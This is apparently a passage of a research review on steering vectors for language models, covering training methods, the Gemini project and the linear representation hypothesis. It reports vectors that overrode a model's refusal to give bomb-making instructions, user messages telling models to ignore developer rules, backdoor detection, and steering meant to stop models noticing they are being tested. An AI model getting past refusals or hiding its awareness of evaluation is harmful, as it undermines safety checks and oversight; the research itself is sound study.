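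### Better training for steering vectors

Vectors did much better when trained with Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), which Wu, Yu and colleagues introduced in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025). RePS uses pairs of answers to the same request, one with the concept and one without. Training adjusts the vector so that adding it to the model's activations makes the answer with the concept more likely than the other, while removing the activations' component along the vector makes it less likely than the other.

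| Model | Prompting | Difference-in-means | RePS vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | .698 | .297 | .756 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | .731 | .178 | .606 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | .322 | .892 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 1.072 | .158 | .624 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.486 | – | 1.230 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.547 | – | 1.269 |

The RePS vector beat prompting in one setting, on the smallest model. On the largest, it reached 82% of prompting's score. The two Gemma 3 rows come from a smaller set of concepts and longer answers, so they are not comparable with the rows above them. The comparison shows that adding a single vector can work far better than the difference-in-means results suggest. However, RePS lacks the main convenience of activation addition because it needs training data and optimization.

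Trained vectors had a clearer advantage when users tried to override the developer's instructions. The researchers told models to avoid certain concepts, then sent user messages telling them to ignore that rule. Responses were scored out of 2 for suppressing the forbidden content while remaining fluent and relevant. On Gemma-3-27B, a system prompt scored 0.275 and the RePS vector scored 0.734. Larger models were more vulnerable to this attack when relying on a prompt, apparently because they follow instructions better, including the attacker's. Without an attack, prompting suppressed concepts better than vectors did on every model.

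*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* describes fine-tuning one copy of a model towards a behavior and another towards its opposite, then subtracting one set of weight changes from the other. Steering with the resulting weight direction often generalized further than activation steering, but it required two small fine-tuning runs.

### The Gemini project

At Google DeepMind, Turner tested steering on Gemini, a commercial model. CAA had done well on Gemini 1.0, but early results suggested that this success did not carry over to Gemini 1.5. The team therefore trained vectors with bidirectional preference optimization, a forerunner of RePS, on 256 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

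On the first version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, the vector raised accuracy by 16 percentage points, compared with 17.8 for LoRA. Putting the same 256 questions and answers in the prompt raised it by about 4 points, from 74.6% to 78.8%. An internal client also preferred the steered model to one with a system prompt.

Google then updated the model. On the second version, the vector still raised accuracy from 75% to 92.6%, but 256 examples in the prompt now gave 95%, and LoRA did at least as well. The client now preferred the system prompt. The new model was far better at learning from examples in its prompt, while the vector was not much weaker than before. The team concluded that the first version had been unusually poor at learning from examples, and they ended the project because steering no longer beat the simpler methods.

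The team also discovered that the vector's early improvement on HaluEval, a test of recognizing made-up answers, had appeared only because they had reversed the correct and incorrect labels. They also came to think that TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions were poor, so the vector may have helped the model spot patterns in the questions rather than made it more truthful.

### Larger and newer models

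If larger models are better at following prompts, steering has to improve to remain competitive with prompting, but it may instead get harder as models grow. The 2026 post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* tests whether steering can make Google's Gemma 3 models believe something false, because some researchers hope to use steering to stop models from noticing that they are being tested. This test is much closer to activation addition than the benchmarks are, since each vector came from a single contrast pair.

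The author asked the model, "What type of bird is a caracara?" The correct answer is a falcon. The author took the activations at "owl" and "hawk" in otherwise identical sentences about the caracara, subtracted one from the other, and added the difference at a range of strengths. At each strength, they counted how many answers contained "owl" and checked how well the model still solved five simple Python problems.

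Smaller models had a range of steering strengths at which they wrongly called the bird an owl but could still program, whereas larger models became incoherent before they gave that answer. Questions about a capital city and a planet showed the same trend across the three smaller models, although the planet question was surprisingly easy to steer. The author suspects that larger models store facts more redundantly across their layers, so that a change at one layer is not enough to override them.

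The experiment is small, and its author presents it as a warning rather than a proof. A specific, well-known fact may be an especially difficult target, and the author says a lack of skill at steering may explain some of the failures. Commenters recommended steering at several layers and trying more diverse questions, and said better methods might keep working as models get larger. The author is mainly concerned about the trend with model size. The Eiffel Tower vector's failure on Llama-13B fits that trend, though Turner's group had not adjusted the settings for that model.

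One commenter on the post reported more encouraging early results for a different method, which steers a model by changing its weights instead of adding a vector to its activations. The commenter said that it worked better than activation steering when applied to models' awareness of being tested, and that trials on Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters showed no clear limit as size increased.

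## What the results show about linear representations

Turner's group presented its results as evidence that GPT-2-XL has linear directions for features such as anger, weddings and conspiracy theories. The linear representation hypothesis is the general claim that a model represents concepts as directions in its activation space. *A sober look at steering vectors for LLMs* points out that much work on steering assumes this hypothesis without saying so. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, cites the activation addition paper as a good source for the hypothesis and then argues against relying on it.

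The dispute involves at least five claims:

- Adding a certain direction to the activations causes a certain behavior.
- The model itself uses that direction to represent the concept.
- A larger multiple of the direction means more of the concept.
- Adding two directions combines two concepts.
- The model represents every concept in this way.

Someone can accept that adding a direction causes a behavior and still reject everything else on the list.

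### Steering compared with probes

Linear probes offer another kind of evidence for linear representations. A probe computes w · h + b from an activation h and classifies a text as angry, for example, if the result is above zero. Training finds the weights w and offset b that make these classifications accurate. A successful probe shows that the activations contain easily readable information about anger, but the model's later layers may not use it. Turner's group argued that steering is stronger evidence because it shows causation. Adding the "Anger" − "Calm" vector changed what the model wrote, so the later layers must respond to something in that direction.

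Aryan Bhatt put the idea into a formula. Let f stand for the layers before the injection and g for the layers after it, so that an ordinary run on a prompt x computes g(f(x)). Leaving out the coefficient, steering with Love−Hate computes

g(f(Love) − f(Hate) + f(x))

Both f and g are highly nonlinear. During training, g only received activations that f computed from a single text, never sums of activations from three different texts. It still produces sensible output from such a sum, which suggests that the activations at that layer have some additive structure.

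The formula adds a vector at only one layer, and steering could work even if f(Love) − f(Hate) were a mixture of many features. Turner's group warned that there need not be a "wedding" direction. The " weddings" vector is a difference between complete activations, so it contains whatever the model computed about that word. This could include information about parties, churches, plural nouns and likely next words, and any mixture of these might make the model write about weddings.

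Random vectors of the same length did not make the model's output angry, so the vector's direction matters. This is good evidence that adding a direction can cause a behavior. But the experimenter supplied the vector, so the experiment does not show that the model produces the same vector when it processes ordinary angry text.

### Vectors found without a contrast pair

With a contrast pair, the experimenter decides in advance which concept to look for. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, did without one. Their method adds a vector θ to the residual stream at an early layer and trains it to change the activations at a later layer as much as possible. For a single prompt, the basic objective is to maximize

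Σ ‖z(θ) − z(0)‖², with ‖θ‖ = R

where the sum runs over token positions, z(θ) is the later activation with the vector added, z(0) is the same activation without it, and R is a fixed length. The objective contains no description of any behavior. Different random starting points lead to different vectors, and the researchers can also force each new vector to be orthogonal (at right angles) to the earlier ones.

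In most of the examples, adding a vector of intermediate length produced fluent and varied text. The researchers had worried that short vectors would do nothing and long ones would produce gibberish. Random vectors of the same intermediate length usually just led the model to reword its normal answer.

A vector trained on one arithmetic prompt made the small model Qwen-1.8B reason step by step and raised its accuracy on other problems of the same kind from 11% to 63%. The method also exposed backdoors, hidden behaviors that the researchers had planted by fine-tuning, though it missed some subtler ones.

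For the larger Qwen-14B-Chat, they trained 32 orthogonal vectors on a request for bomb-making instructions. Most only reworded the model's refusal. Two made it comply, and two made it answer as if the question were about a fantasy game, such as Dungeons and Dragons. The fantasy vectors had the same effect on other ambiguous questions, such as "How do I mine for diamonds?"

The optimization objective included nothing about step-by-step reasoning or fantasy games, so these vectors must have triggered abilities the models already had. Mack and Turner argue that if a vector has an unusually large effect for its length, later layers must use the directions it contains. They add that some of these directions may be meaningful only on unusual inputs. Later layers may therefore respond to directions that ordinary text rarely or never produces.

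Mack and Turner's method does not let users choose a behavior in advance. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* points out that they had to search through all 32 vectors to find the ones that overrode refusal.

### Hundreds of directions for one behavior

Jacob G-W (2024), in *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors*, found many orthogonal vectors that each make a model write code. This is evidence against the model having a single direction for writing code, because vectors orthogonal to that direction should not have this effect. G-W started from a vector of length 7, found with Mack and Turner's method, that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat answer in Python. G-W then trained new vectors at layer 8 to reproduce the average activations that the original had caused at layer 16. After each training step, G-W removed any component of the new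 vector along the original or the new ones already found.

The model's residual stream has 2,048 dimensions, so at most 2,048 vectors can be mutually orthogonal. The procedure produced 1,558 before the rest shrank towards zero. More than 800 made the model write code, mostly in Python. Roughly the first 700 gave almost the same next-token probabilities as the original vector. After about the thousandth, most vectors produced either a refusal or a harmful answer to the test prompt, which asked how to build a bomb.

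Suppose later layers detect "write code" by measuring how far the activations extend along one direction u. Adding a vector v changes that measurement by v · u, which is zero if v is orthogonal to u. So if the original vector pointed exactly along u, none of the vectors orthogonal to it should have worked.

However, the original vector might only approximate u, and each new vector might have a small component along u. The new vectors were much longer than the original, which could make up for the small components. When G-W shortened some of the new vectors to length 7, those vectors no longer made the model write code.

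The averaging results count against this explanation. Averaging keeps the shared component along u and shrinks the unrelated parts, so the average should work at least as well as the separate vectors. But the average of the first two vectors produced code only some of the time, and the average of the first 20 produced an ordinary refusal.

A comment on the post suggests that the averaged vectors were too short. The average of n orthogonal vectors of equal length is 1/√n as long as each of them, so averaging 20 leaves about 22% of the length. Each vector is also scaled down to a twentieth of its original strength. If each vector works through its own direction, and only above some minimum strength, the average would fail. That would explain the result, but it would also mean that there is no single code direction.

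G-W considered two explanations and found neither fully convincing. One is that the model may represent a common concept such as code redundantly, so that it can use whichever direction interferes least with other concepts, though this would hardly require 800 directions. G-W did find fewer close substitutes for vectors that made the model respond as an alien species or set a science problem, which fits this explanation because such responses are presumably less common in the training text.

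The other explanation is that the new vectors are adversarial, meaning they trigger the behavior even though the model never produces them itself. They are very long, which suggests this, although the training procedure did not penalize length. G-W proposed testing this directly by letting the model write code normally and checking whether any of the vectors appear strongly in its residual stream.

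In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla used sparse autoencoders to break steering vectors down into features and checked whether the feature for the intended concept was among the top 20. Across 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of Gemma-2-2B, it was there at most 0.4% of the time, no better than chance. This suggests that steering vectors can work without containing the model's own representation of a concept. But the test assumes that the autoencoders found and labeled the right features, and results on AxBench had already put that in doubt.

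### Whether a larger multiple means more of a concept

In July 2024, Chris Olah of Anthropic set out two principles that Hewitt later tested. "Intensity as scaling" means the length of a feature's vector reflects how strongly the feature is present, or perhaps the model's confidence that it is present. "Composition as addition" means the model represents two features together by adding their vectors.

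Anyone who raises the injection coefficient to get a stronger effect assumes that scaling a vector scales the intensity of what it represents. This often holds over a limited range. Mack and Turner even found a case where reversing the sign reversed the behavior. When they subtracted a vector that overrode refusal, the model refused to explain how to tie shoes. The maze vectors, however, worked in only one direction, and "Anger" − "Calm" with a coefficient of +2,000 left the text readable but not obviously angrier.

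A larger multiple of the vector could also increase the model's confidence in a concept, rather than the amount of that concept. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) proposes that a stronger vector raises the model's belief in a concept, much as extra examples in a prompt do. The theory predicts that behavior changes suddenly as examples accumulate, and that steering shifts the point where this happens. The paper tests the theory in five domains where the model can take on a persona.

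Increasing the coefficient in even steps could have an uneven effect. For example, if each unit of the coefficient adds 2 to the log-odds of some persona, starting from −4, the probability of the persona would rise from 2% to 12%, 50%, 88% and then 98%, with most of the change in the middle two steps.

Hewitt found a more serious exception by training a single vector v to steer common language models for four tasks, each at a different strength. Multiplying v by α₁ steers for one task alone, multiplying it by α₂ steers for another alone, and so on. One of the tasks was to write responses with negative sentiment. The training raised the probability of the desired responses, with a penalty based on KL divergence. If the vector's length only measured the amount of a concept, increasing it should have made the responses more negative, or eventually incoherent, rather than switching the model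 to a different task.

Simple functions can behave like this. Let x be the length of the activation along v, and consider

max(0, x − 1) − 2 max(0, x − 2) + max(0, x − 3)

Three neurons of the simplest kind can compute a function that is zero until x = 1, rises to 1 at x = 2, then returns to zero at x = 3 and stays there. A network with several such bumps at different values of x could respond to one direction with a different behavior at each strength.

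### Whether adding directions combines concepts

Turner and colleagues hoped that steering could combine abilities in ways that prompting cannot. They imagine a model trained to imitate eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians. Nothing in its training text is both eloquent and mathematical, so there may be no prompt that makes it write eloquent mathematics, but steering might activate the circuitry for both at once. But their evidence for combining vectors was limited to brief tests that "sometimes" worked. Hewitt also cites two papers, from 2024 and 2026, in which researchers had trouble steering reliably for several concepts at once, although both papers offer techniques that help.

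In Hewitt's second experiment, one vector steers the model toward one task and a second vector steers it toward another, but their sum steers it toward an unrelated third task. The sum has a clear effect of its own, whereas in ordinary interference two vectors weaken each other or garble the text. This result only requires three points in activation space that produce different behaviors, with one point being the sum of the other two. A space with thousands of dimensions contains many candidates for an optimizer to find.

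### Are trained vectors a fair test?

A defender of the hypothesis could object that Hewitt's vectors are unnatural. An optimizer that can adjust thousands of numbers may find vectors that the model never produces, and these may reveal little about how the model normally represents concepts. Turner's group preferred subtraction to optimization for a similar reason.

Hewitt sees no reason to consider activation differences more natural than trained vectors, since averages of activations in a space with thousands of dimensions are also odd, and trained vectors steer better with less damage to the text. Hewitt accepts that a definition of naturalness that excludes the counterexamples may exist, but challenges anyone who thinks naturalness matters to give one and show that it excludes them.

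The point about performance is not very convincing. A trained vector may steer well because the optimizer found responses that ordinary text never triggers. The demand for a definition is harder to answer.

Africa's *Some Intuitions on Steering Vectors* (2026) argues, by contrast, that we should expect differences between average activations to work, partly because they are natural in some sense. The idea is plausible, since both averages come from activations that the model computed on actual text. Hewitt sees some merit in it, but replies that these vectors don't steer especially well and that adding them does not necessarily produce natural activations. For example, at a coefficient of +10, Turner's "Anger" − "Calm" vector was so much longer than the activations it was added to that the result was far from anything the model would normally compute.

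The output vectors of a model's own neurons are natural in a more precise sense, because the model itself adds multiples of them to its activations when those neurons are active. A neuron in a feedforward step computes a number a from the activations and adds a × w to the residual stream, where w is the neuron's fixed output vector.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used neurons' output vectors to steer open-weight models. They chose the neurons based on what activated them and what they contributed to the output, without training or labeled examples. The vectors steered behavior about as well as trained methods.

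The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reports that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contributes "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool.

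These findings are the most direct evidence here that models use some of the directions that steer them. They do not show that each concept has only one direction. For example, Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. The amount of its vector that a neuron adds also varies with context, so what the vector means within the normal range may not carry over to the much larger multiples a user might choose.

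### Whether every concept is a direction

In *The Strong Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong* (2024), Smith distinguishes the weak hypothesis that models represent some features linearly from the strong hypothesis that they represent all features linearly. A single counterexample would refute the strong hypothesis but not the weak one.

Engels and colleagues (2025) found that language models represent days of the week and months of the year in circles, which need two dimensions rather than a single direction. If the seven days are evenly spaced around their circle, adding the vectors for Monday and Wednesday gives a vector that points towards Tuesday, not a combination of the two days. A linear readout can still pick out each day, so Hewitt treats this as a richer kind of linear structure.

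Csordás and colleagues (2024) found a clearer exception in recurrent networks, an older type of model that processes a sequence one step at a time. When trained to repeat sequences, these networks learned to represent positions in nonlinear, onion-like layers. The objection about unnatural vectors does not apply here, because nobody designed the training to produce a counterexample. But these networks are quite different from large language models.

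*Unsupervised discovery of steering vectors* searched for new behaviors in Qwen1.5-14B without assuming that they were linear. It trained 20 LoRAs to change the model's behavior, then tried to reproduce each change with an average activation difference. Five of the 20 corresponded to linear vectors that could steer the model and had a clear interpretation. The other 15 are not all evidence against linearity, since some may have failed because they lacked a clear interpretation.

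The weak hypothesis fits Braun and colleagues' uneven results, since steering should work best for behaviors that have a coherent direction. Hewitt also accepts that some directions may be truly linear, and objects only to relying on linearity in safety work. On this view, researchers should expect a model to process any added vector in complicated ways. They would need to retest a vector that works at a coefficient of +5 before using it at +10 or combining it with a second vector.
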